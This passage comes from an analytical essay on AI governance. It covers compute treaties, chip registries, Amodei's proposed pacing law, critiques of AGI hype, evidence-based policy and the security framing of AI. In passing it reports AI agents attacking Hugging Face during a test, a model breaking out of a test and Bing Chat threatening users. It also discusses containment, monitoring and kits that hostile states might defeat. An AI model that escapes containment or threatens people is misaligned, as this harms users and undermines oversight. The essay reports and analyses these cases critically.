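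A registry shows where chips are but not what they are used for. Marsh also proposes a kit that would let a data centre run models from an approved list but not train new ones. Unplugging the chips altogether would cost AI companies most of their income, and he expects them to lobby hard against any deal that required it. The government would pay for working designs, test them in small data centres and then require new data centres to be ready for quick conversion. Converting a large share of the country's computing would take a few thousand vetted installers and auditors. The proposal also needs further research, because nobody has yet built a kit that a hostile state could not defeat.

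Marsh is much less sure about measures that would strengthen the American position in a race, such as export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, preparations to sabotage Chinese data centres, and a government-run "Manhattan Project". Export controls could make China more willing to make a deal but America less willing, and they encourage China to make its own chips. He even has doubts about security good enough to keep out hostile states.

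Marsh argues that some of the most expensive policies might make things worse even if powerful AI came soon. The earlier calculations assumed that an expensive policy would be useful in that case and wasteful if powerful AI came late. If Marsh is right, even a confident forecast that powerful AI is near would not be enough to justify these policies. This may be why Marsh recommends a committee and a database despite being so pessimistic about the outcome.

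### A treaty to stop

Scher and colleagues have fewer doubts about the destination. They drafted a treaty to postpone artificial superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, for decades if necessary. The United States and China would lead a coalition that every other country could join. Its main terms are strict:

- Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations. Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be free of both.
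- Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.
- Governments would prohibit research that makes general AI more capable or makes the treaty harder to verify. They would check compliance through interviews with researchers, whistleblowers and intelligence work.
- Members would deny chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside the treaty. If diplomacy and sanctions failed, they could take further steps to disrupt a dangerous project.

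If an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about two years to perform 10²⁴, so a small unmonitored group could not easily train a forbidden model in secret. Some existing models exceed the upper limit. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using such models but could not train new ones on that scale.

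Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think a treaty that limited only computing would fail as algorithms improved. The labs hope that AI could itself solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. If it could, a short pause might be enough. Scher and colleagues reply that the first systems able to do this might not be trustworthy, and that safer, weaker ones might not be capable enough.

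Much of their case depends on how likely disaster is. They say that many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%, and that no other industry would be allowed to run such a risk. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task, so most gave a lower chance. Even a 1% risk would be alarming for most technologies, but it would be a weaker reason to stop for decades.

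The draft dates from November 2025. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for it did not exist, and suggest starting with openness and confidence-building between governments. These first stages look much like the preparations Marsh and Barnett recommend.

### What the labs asked for, and what they did

*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' letter that prompted Fist and colleagues' recommendations, asked the US government in July 2026 to support work on some of the same tools. It had 1,134 signatures at its launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and more soon afterwards. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison lists OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as well as Amodei and Clark among the signatories. The letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum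 grows for safety slowdown* (2026), slowing down is difficult because no lab can risk doing so alone, even if each wants the whole industry to.

By then the US government had already held some models back. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These measures limited who could use the models, but they do not by themselves stop a lab from training the next one.

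Amodei argued more directly in his September essay that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones, but that an extra year or two of safety research could now greatly reduce the risk. He asked companies to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with employee-like access who could check whether a lab was keeping its promises. He also wanted companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and governments to seek an understanding with China while keeping their export controls. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to accept evaluators too. Elon Musk also backed the essay, but according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought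 research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed a law based on five principles in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the frontier. Under the proposal, as detailed in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a lab that trained a much more capable model could not use it to develop a successor for the first 60 to 90 days, except for work on safety. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Regulators could also block the training or use of models that passed certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety. Amodei does not say what those levels should be.

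He prefers capability thresholds to the limits on computing power that Scher and colleagues want. Capability is closer to what people fear, and a threshold based on it would not go out of date as algorithms improve. But a government can measure computing power before training starts. As Barnett points out, nobody knows what a model can do until someone has trained it, and by his reasoning that may be too late.

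Anthropic also took some steps on its own. It postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no particular incident prompted the delay and that it could last longer. The company moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account, reports that Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. The company also adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period. Amodei describes these measures as experiments, so the company could drop them.

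The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the 14-day wait is almost worthless. In September he compared Amodei to someone driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes to slow from 90 km/h to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) now thinks 85 km/h would have been more accurate than 50. He supposes that six more generations of Anthropic's Claude might follow once self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, while the legal minimum that Amodei proposes would total between 360 and 540 days. Both figures probably overstate the delay, because staff and older models could continue the research during each wait.

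Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. They have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Amodei rejects a stop as infeasible and undesirable, although he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

### Enforcement and concentrated power

A rule against large training runs is probably the easiest part to enforce, because a few factories make nearly all the best chips and most of those chips end up in large data centres. Military sites are harder to check, because a government might refuse to admit foreign inspectors even if it had no secret AI project there, and its rivals would then suspect one. Barnett replies that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep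 mistrust.

That precedent is less helpful for restrictions on research, since inspectors can't count ideas the way they count missiles. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, few enough for governments to interview. Interviews might work for a while, but they would become much less useful if AI systems could do the research. Barnett says that enforcing the rules against a country that openly broke them might, in extreme cases, take military force, and he expects leaders who were worried enough to restrain their own companies to follow through. Leaders of other countries might not be as worried, however, and a strike on a data centre could start a war.

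These powers could be misused. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who would control it. Other critics worry more about the labs. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but doesn't think the industry should police itself. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the large AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

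Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse a system for monitoring chips and researchers. They answer that the present course is worse, because between one and ten people at a private company could end up controlling superintelligence. This reply is strong if superintelligence is near, but if it is decades away, governments would have gained these powers without a comparable danger to justify them. Safeguards such as a narrow legal scope and supervision by several countries would reduce the risk of abuse but not eliminate it.

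### Lost benefits and rivals

Delay would also postpone whatever good AI might do. The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) points to progress in medicine and mathematics since earlier warnings about AI. Amodei, who has higher hopes for AI than most of his critics, thinks it could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. On this view, even a short delay could lead to many deaths.

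A rough calculation suggests how long a delay would be worthwhile. About 60 million people die each year out of a little over 8 billion, so a 10% chance of extinction means as many expected deaths as 13 years of deaths from all causes. Even if AI would otherwise end all deaths immediately, a halt that removed the whole risk could therefore last about 13 years before it led to more deaths than it prevented among people alive today. More realistic assumptions about medical progress, or concern for future generations, would justify a longer halt. A smaller risk, or a halt that removed only part of it, would justify a shorter one. This reasoning supports Amodei's year or two fairly easily, but a halt of several decades needs stronger assumptions.

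The calculation assumes that everyone stops. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, so they insist on a treaty. A treaty looked unlikely in September. The blogger Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China called Amodei's plan a "Cold War playbook". China had some reason for suspicion, since Amodei wanted it to cooperate on safety while the United States kept its best chips from it. The two governments have since agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, which is a start but falls far short of inspections.

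Competition between American companies continued too. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Even Anthropic kept announcing more powerful models after the September essay, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. Supporters of binding rules can fairly reply that they predicted this. If competition prevents any company from slowing down alone, the failure of voluntary restraint is a reason to have a law.

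### If the forecast is wrong

Clark's worry about false alarms has a possible precedent. The Blaze recalls that in 2019, when Amodei was OpenAI's research director, the company withheld the full version of GPT-2 for fear of fake news and spam. GPT-2 now looks primitive. The comparison is imperfect, because OpenAI was worried about misuse rather than the end of civilisation, and it gave up very little by withholding one model for a while. A treaty that stopped research for years would mean giving up far more. If nothing terrible happened, it might also be impossible to tell whether the treaty had worked or had never been necessary.

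In March 2025, Clark's company expected powerful AI as soon as late 2026 or 2027. He thought moderate measures were too weak for that timeline, but he did not say which costlier measures he supported. His caution leaves him open to the complaint from the other side that, if he and his colleagues believed their forecast, they should presumably have asked for policies that matched it.

Clark can reply that he wasn't certain of the date, and that a failed attempt at heavy regulation might have left the public less protected than a successful attempt at light regulation. That was a reasonable judgement about politics, but it meant that one of the few companies with early knowledge of the danger spent more than a year asking for less than it thought a short timeline would require. Governments could have used that year to begin work on chip monitoring or an inspection system, neither of which depended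 on a public panic.

Anthropic has a better answer to a similar complaint about the gap between its own 14 days and the 60 to 90 that Amodei wants in law. A lab that waits alone loses ground to its rivals, while a law would delay all the American labs. Investors do not seem to have expected the voluntary measures to hurt the company much. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Reuters, reports that the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news.

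## The case that timeline-based policy follows industry hype

Anthropic's shares rose when it announced that it was slowing down. People who think that forecasts of AGI are mostly hype would not find this surprising, because a company that warns about the power of its product is also advertising it. They usually make several complaints at once. In an article for the website Tech Policy Press, Salvaggio (2025), in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, makes all four of these:

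- AGI is unlikely to arrive within a few years.
- The companies that promise it profit when others believe them.
- Attention to AGI crowds out problems that exist now.
- Governments should ask for specific evidence before they act on such promises.

A good reply to one of these claims may not answer the others. If AGI arrived in 2028, only the claim about dates would be false. The companies would still have had a financial interest in their forecast, and someone denied a loan in 2026 because of a faulty algorithm would still have needed help. It might even have been right to ask for more evidence in 2026, just as it can be right to refuse a bet that would have won. AGI could also be decades away even if everyone who predicts it sooner is sincere.

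### Whether AGI is near

Critics often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, in which 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI (AAAI, 2025). The survey drew 475 responses and was part of a study of the future of AI research that 24 experienced researchers carried out between summer 2024 and spring 2025. Two thirds of the respondents worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, about a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America.

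Salvaggio's title claims more than this. The question was about a method, so someone could have answered "very unlikely" whether they expected a new method to produce AGI by 2030 or expected AGI never to arrive. The 76% may also come from far fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% answered the questions about reasoning, and only 31% answered those about robots and other AI with a physical body. If the share for AGI was in that range, between about 150 and 260 people answered.

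Surveys with more alarming results can have a similar weakness. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, half the respondents to a survey by the research group AI Impacts gave at least a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. But Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI who sat on its 2025 panel, declined to take part because he thought many of the questions assumed an existential-risk perspective. If others declined for the same reason, the survey would overstate how worried the field was.

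The technical reasons for doubt are more informative than the percentages. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that the AAAI panel found current systems bad at long-term planning, unable to learn continuously and without a structured memory of past events. O'Shaughnessy (2023) made an earlier version of the argument in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign policy think tank. He thought much of the urgency came from extrapolating one recent trend, in which more data and computing power produced better models. Developers might run out of good text to train on, and rising costs would be hard to sustain, especially if investors lost enthusiasm.

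Investors have not lost it so far, and models have kept improving, notably at programming and cyberattack. This counts against the idea, common in 2025, that the existing approach had reached a dead end. It doesn't show that AGI is near, because a system can be excellent at programming and still be unable to do most jobs. A survey from before these improvements can't show what the same researchers think now.

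### Fast progress with slow effects

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a version of the sceptical case that does not depend on progress stalling. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they count as normal despite their enormous effects. They mean "normal" as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat AI. Whether AI is normal was still being debated in May 2026, when the journalist Derek Thompson called it "the fundamental question" in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*.

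A later guide in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, divides the path from invention to social effect into four stages. Developers create a model with a new ability and then build it into products. People then have to learn to use the products, and finally organisations and laws have to change. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can go, and a more capable model removes few of them. For example, hardly anyone used OpenAI's "thinking" models for nearly a year after their release, until GPT-5 began to choose the right model automatically. Changing institutions can take much longer. Air traffic control still depends on mid-20th-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

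On this view, even AI that could improve itself would not transform the economy quickly, because most of the obstacles are outside the AI. Narayanan and Kapoor were puzzled when disappointment with GPT-5 brought them new readers, because they had never predicted that models would stop improving. They said that a breakthrough the next day should not count against their view.

It is hard to say what evidence would count against Narayanan and Kapoor's view. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which superintelligence arrives soon, and they reply that the world in 2027 will look pretty much as it did in 2025. By late 2026 both sides could claim to be right, because most people's jobs had not changed beyond recognition but bank chiefs had attended an emergency meeting about an AI model.

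They do make two predictions that are more specific. They expect that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, particularly teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The second prediction covers only persuasion that harms the person persuaded. An AI that raised more money for charity than professional fundraisers would not clearly refute it, since the donors might be glad to have given.

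The weakest part of Narayanan and Kapoor's theory is the claim that AI's risks appear "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed". The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a test, and the attack didn't depend on any customer adopting them. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly respond that this was a failure of containment, and that they recommend containment. They think people can control AI with methods such as auditing, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and limits on what a system can access, without first solving the problem of giving it the right goals. But someone has to apply those methods inside the companies during development, because slow adoption by the rest of the economy doesn't protect against an accident in a lab.

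### Resilience or restriction

*AI as Normal Technology* also recommends resilience over nonproliferation. Nonproliferation means restricting powerful models to a few organisations, through measures such as licences or limits on releasing weights. Narayanan and Kapoor think it concentrates power and creates single points of failure, because everyone's safety depends on those organisations doing their jobs well. Resilience means assuming that dangerous abilities will spread and preparing to limit the damage.

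Events in 2026 gave Narayanan and Kapoor some support, since restricting Mythos had kept it from the agency that defends American critical infrastructure. But resilience takes time, because even if a government gives defenders early access to a model that finds software flaws, hospitals and water companies still have to install the repairs. A government can also relax restrictions on a model later, but nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public. The choice between resilience and restriction therefore depends partly on how soon dangerous abilities will arrive and how quickly defences can improve. Narayanan and Kapoor have good reasons to prefer resilience if both take decades, but those reasons are weaker if the abilities arrive next year.

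*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to their essay, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may well be so, but a comforting theory can still be correct, and so can a forecast that someone profits from.

### Who gains from the forecast

AI companies have a financial motive to promise AGI. In April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion, then the largest funding round for a private technology start-up, with the stated aim of funding AGI research. Investors would presumably have offered less for a more modest goal, such as better office software. Companies are also under pressure to keep making the promise. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who helped to organise the AAAI study, told Live Science that they had invested too much to be able to admit a mistake (*Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*).

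Critics say that the companies also benefit from warnings. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, argue that talk of extinction "conveniently focuses on risks that don't threaten current business models". On this view, the companies keep making profits if AI stays under control, and profits won't matter if it causes extinction. In the meantime, the companies look responsible and face fewer questions about what their products do today.

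O'Shaughnessy gives two examples from 2023. When Altman testified to Congress, he proposed licences for future AI systems but said they were not for "what these models are capable of today". He brushed off questions about privacy and copyright, which mattered much more to OpenAI's immediate profits. The voluntary commitments that the White House negotiated with AI companies that year also applied only to models more powerful than any then available.

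This described 2023 better than it describes 2026. Since then, the US government has held back models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Amodei has asked for binding rules. Companies could once look responsible for free by warning about catastrophic risk. Such warnings can now cost them money, though they can still help a large company by hurting its smaller competitors more.

A motive to say something does not make it false. Suppose a minister puts the chance of AGI by 2030 at 20% and then hears a chief executive predict it. If he was 90% likely to make that prediction whether or not it was true, she should stay at 20%. If he was half as likely to make it when it was false as when it was true, she should move to about 33%. His motives give her no reason to go below 20%, unless she got that figure from listening to people like him. That exception matters because much of what governments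 know about frontier AI comes from the companies.

Other people have an interest in playing down AI's dangers. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) examines a well-known article in which 17 researchers called for strong evidence before governments made highly committal policy. Five of the 17, including a vice president of Meta and several founders of AI start-ups, had ties to for-profit companies that the article did not list. An AI company may want investors to think its product will change the world and regulators to think it is harmless. These financial interests are a good reason to seek independent evidence, but a government can't use them to decide which forecast to believe.

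### Promises that escape testing

A more interesting version of the argument about interests is that nobody can prove AGI's promoters wrong. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, contrasts ordinary hype with what he calls deep hype. Ordinary hype surrounds a particular product, and people are disappointed if the product is poor. Deep hype is a promise that civilisation will be transformed at an indefinite date. This promise is "nearly impossible to verify in the present", so it can go on attracting money and attention for much longer.

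Belsunces Gonçalves identifies nine kinds of uncertainty that sustain hype about AGI. Four concern AGI itself: what it is, what it would be used for, when it will arrive and how it will make money. The other five concern its consequences for government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics. Because the arrival date is uncertain, promoters can say that AGI is close when they want investment and still some way off when somebody asks for results. Belsunces Gonçalves thinks that frightening predictions work much as hopeful ones do, because both make the technology seem inevitable and its builders indispensable.

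This fits some promises very well. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has talked of colonising the galaxy, and no investor will be able to check that soon. It fits short timelines less well, because people can check them within a few years, provided they agree on what they are checking. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, estimated in 2011 a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, and Anthropic gave the White House an even earlier date.

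The argument is strongest where people disagree about what AGI means, as they often do. Salvaggio describes a conversation between the journalist Ezra Klein and Ben Buchanan, who had advised the Biden White House on AI. They began with a system that could do basically anything a person could do at a computer, only better, but ended with systems that could replace people in cognitively demanding jobs. Salvaggio points out that the second description could fit a calculator. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft has suggested a test in which an AI turns $100,000 into $1 million, while OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly defined AGI by $100 billion in profits. With so many definitions available, a forecaster whose date has passed can usually find one that AI has met, while a sceptic can use another to argue that the forecast was wrong.

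A precise definition would fix much of this, but it probably wouldn't satisfy Belsunces Gonçalves, who regards AGI as a fiction that serves its promoters' political aims. His evidence is a collection of the promoters' statements, which can show how they talk about an uncertain technology, and perhaps why investors listen, but not that the technology is impossible. The claim that AGI will never work is also hard to test now.

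### Present harms

Even an accurate forecast might draw attention away from something more important. O'Shaughnessy argued that governments could in theory deal with both current AI and superintelligence, but that their time, money and political capital are limited. He noted that Britain's 2023 summit was about "safety" rather than privacy, jobs or human rights. He also worried that treating superintelligence as a security matter would move decisions to bodies such as the National Security Council, where civil rights groups have little access.

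Some researchers see the same problem in AI research. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul et al., 2025) identifies six ways in which pursuing AGI leads the field to choose bad goals. Salvaggio, a co-author, applies these to policy. One is putting off difficult decisions in the hope that a general system will resolve them, as when companies use more energy now because AGI might later fix the climate. Another is excluding people with a stake in the result, such as labour unions, which have had little say in a project whose declared purpose is to transform work.

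Loi and colleagues think the conflict is about more than competition for money. They take long-term risks seriously, but object to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions. If you multiply even a 1% chance of extinction by all the people who might ever live, the result outweighs any harm to people alive today. Human rights then look unimportant because nobody can give them a comparable number. Loi and colleagues also point out that the 1% is somebody's opinion, unlike the probability of a coin landing heads.

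These are serious problems for longtermism, but much of the case for acting on short timelines doesn't depend on it. If powerful AI arrives in a few years, the people it endangers are mostly alive now. The earlier calculation of how long a delay would be worthwhile counted only them. Someone who rejects all calculations about future generations can still worry about a cyberattack in 2027. However, the objection that the probabilities are invented applies to the case for acting on short timelines as well as to longtermism.

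The evidence that attention to AGI has displaced other work is also fairly weak. Loi and colleagues report that the foundation Open Philanthropy directed $336 million to AI safety research, but nobody has shown that the money would otherwise have gone to privacy or workers' rights. O'Shaughnessy's example of the White House commitments is better evidence, because the negotiators had only one agreement to write and largely left existing products out of it.

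Negotiators could have written it differently, since some measures help with both kinds of harm. A duty to report serious incidents can cover both a chatbot that endangers a child and a model that breaks out of a test. Whistleblower protections apply to people whatever they have found. The AI abilities behind the two kinds of harm also overlap. The AAAI panel observed that more capable AI had made old problems worse. Romance scammers, for example, use it to change their faces during live video calls. In the panel's survey, about 56% of respondents thought researchers working on short-term ethics and those working on long-term risks should coordinate better.

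This reply works for reporting and for much outside evaluation. It doesn't work for a treaty on computing power, a registry of chips, or testing for biological weapons, none of which would help the person who was refused a loan. A legislature with time for one AI bill would have to choose, and the critics are right that a vivid forecast could lead it to choose badly, though it could also make the opposite mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect no sudden transformation, think it is most useful to find policies that both sides can support, and they expect even these to be very hard to achieve.

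### Waiting for evidence

The remaining argument is against basing policy on forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in their book *AI Snake Oil* that estimates of the probability of disaster from AGI are meaningless because there are no past cases to calibrate them. They also think forecasts have been a poor guide to AI's effects on society. Many people expected AI to manipulate elections, which has not happened on the predicted scale, while few expected chatbots to draw some users into delusions. They would rather governments could respond quickly to surprises, and they are developing a system to detect when AI agents have reached important levels of ability.

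Politicians have used similar reasoning. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, he said policy must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Several members of Congress had told him there was little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties.

Casper and colleagues reply that waiting for evidence can prevent anyone from collecting it. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users. Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report explaining what had gone wrong, so other developers could not learn from it. Lawyers also commonly advise companies not to put safety concerns in writing, because an opponent could use the documents in court. If regulators demand proof before they require disclosure, a company can avoid regulation by not looking for problems.

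A lack of past disasters is also weak evidence that a changing system is safe. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown successfully nine times before it broke apart in 1986, and that record made it easier to ignore the engineers' warnings.

Casper and colleagues propose treating substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with AI, differently from process rules, which govern how they go about it. Ignorance can be a good reason to delay a substantive rule, but it is a poor reason to delay a process rule that would reduce that ignorance. The researchers list 15 process measures, including the registration of frontier models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and records of computing power. By their count, the European Union fully met nine of the 15 in February 2025, and Britain and the United States met one each.

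They underplay the costs a little. Registering a model only takes paperwork, but a thorough independent assessment takes skilled staff and could delay a release. Their historical comparison is also weaker than it looks. They quote tobacco and fossil fuel lobbyists who asked for more evidence in much the same words as today's opponents of AI regulation. But an argument isn't bad because a dishonest person once used it, just as a forecast isn't wrong because the company making it profits. The evidence also differed, since large studies had linked smoking to cancer by the 1960s and no comparable body of research existed on AI catastrophes.

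Still, Casper and colleagues' reply succeeds against anyone who opposes reporting and testing for lack of evidence, though it doesn't answer people who want evidence before a government bans or halts something, and they don't claim it does. Bans and halts pose a harder problem because the first convincing evidence for them might be the disaster they are meant to prevent. Whether this justifies acting earlier depends on how likely one thinks such a disaster is, so the decision still requires the forecast that the critics wanted to exclude.

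People who demand evidence can also support different policies as the evidence changes. O'Shaughnessy acknowledged in 2023 that proof of superintelligence might one day emerge. None has emerged yet, but by the summer of 2026 there was good evidence that AI could carry out serious cyberattacks. Someone who thought SB 1047 premature in 2024 could consistently support rules on cyberattacks now and still oppose a treaty to stop superintelligence. However, much of the evidence on cyberattacks came from Anthropic, and anyone who distrusts the companies' forecasts has the same reason to want outsiders to run the tests.

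## The case that security framing distorts AI policy

Even if independent testers confirmed everything Anthropic has reported about its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, some critics would worry about how governments would respond. They think that officials who treat AI as a matter of national survival will hurry, keep secrets and concentrate on beating China, and that the public will have little say. Some of these critics also think AI is overhyped.

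### What securitisation means

Most people think of security as a condition, so that a country is either safe or in danger. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde treated it as something that people create by speaking. Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, applies their theory to AI. An issue becomes a security issue when four conditions hold:

- Someone with authority, such as a minister or a general, warns of a danger.
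- The speaker says that it threatens the survival of something people value, such as the nation or its way of life. Scholars call this the referent object.
- The speaker claims that the threat justifies measures outside normal politics, such as secrecy or emergency powers.
- An audience whose agreement matters, such as a legislature or the public, accepts the claim.

Without the audience's agreement, there is only a "securitising move", an attempt that may fail.

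Securitisation theory describes how people come to treat something as a threat, whether or not the threat is real. A government could securitise an imaginary plot or an approaching army by the same steps. Saying that someone securitised AI is therefore not in itself a criticism of a policy. A critic also has to show that the emergency measures do harm, or that ordinary ones would have been enough.

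### A Manhattan Project for AGI

On 19 November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan panel that advises Congress, published its annual report. According to MeriTalk, the first of the report's 32 recommendations was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, with a role for the Pentagon.

Congress had set up the commission to give this kind of advice, so it had the standing to be heard. It is less clear that the commission described a threat to survival. In its report, it called the United States and China "neck and neck" in important technologies, according to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the software company Palantir, told Reuters that the first countries to exploit rapid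 technological change can often shift the global balance of power. Such a shift would threaten America's position, but not necessarily its existence.

*U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative* (Martina and Tong, 2024) reported that the commission gave no specific investment strategy for its proposal, which invoked the secret wartime programme to build an atomic bomb. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how a government might take control. The Defense Production Act lets the president compel companies to accept defence contracts and direct scarce supplies. A president might use it to claim so much computing power that nobody outside the government's project could train a frontier model. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that whether this is feasible is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

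The recommendation's audience was Congress, where Axios (2025) found broad bipartisan support for outcompeting China and little for regulating AI. That made Congress receptive, but a legislator can want to beat China without agreeing that AGI is an emergency. The recommendation was therefore a securitising move, and the general mood in Congress is not enough to show that it succeeded.

The Manhattan Project is in one respect an odd precedent for the commission to choose, because it did not keep its secrets. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one, Toby Ord describes how Soviet spies undermined the project's security. He concludes that even with precautions as strict as those at Los Alamos, rivals would remain close behind, leaving very little time for last-minute safety research.

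Hatz also finds that scholars tend not to regard AI competition as a whole as an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon. But she thinks the nuclear comparison is useful, partly because some efforts to control nuclear weapons failed. After World War II, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and China might see an AI agreement that locked in an American lead the same way.

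### Britain's new name

The British case is milder. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. His letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, *Letter AI Security Institute* (2025), named the risks the institute would study, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

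A cabinet minister has the authority to make a securitising move, and Kyle's language came close to the textbook version. Computer Weekly quotes him promising protection from people who would use AI against "our institutions, democratic values, and way of life". But the measures were ordinary, and none required emergency powers. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, and an agreement with Anthropic on using AI for economic growth. The institute would also work with the defence ministry's laboratory.

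Kyle also did not have to persuade an audience of much. He told the committee that the change matched what the public expected of such a body, but a minister can rename part of his department without much public support. In the theory's terms, Britain adopted the language of security without completing a securitisation.

It is harder to say whether the new name distorted the institute's work. Kyle said the work "won't change", and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start, according to DIGIT. But Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* reported that the institute would drop its focus on bias and free speech. Kyle confirmed in his letter that it would not work on these subjects, which he said others were addressing. Both accounts could be true if the institute had never done much work on bias or free speech. The name may matter more later,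 because a researcher at the institute who wanted to study discriminatory hiring software would now have to explain why it was a security problem.

### Borrowed words

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) argue that the word "safety" has also changed its meaning. In their view, AI companies and AI safety organisations have adopted the vocabulary of safety engineering without its standards, and have used the supposed arms race with China to justify this. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry.

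Khlaaf and West's model of good practice is Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped create the methods for analysing nuclear risk. Starr thought that engineers should estimate how likely a reactor was to kill people, and that society should decide how much risk to accept. For nuclear power he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks of ordinary life, and a far lower design target. He did this work during an arms race with the Soviet Union, so Khlaaf and West see no reason why competition with China should excuse governments from setting such limits for AI. Starr was an engineer and proposed the number himself, which slightly weakens their contrast between the engineers' role and society's.

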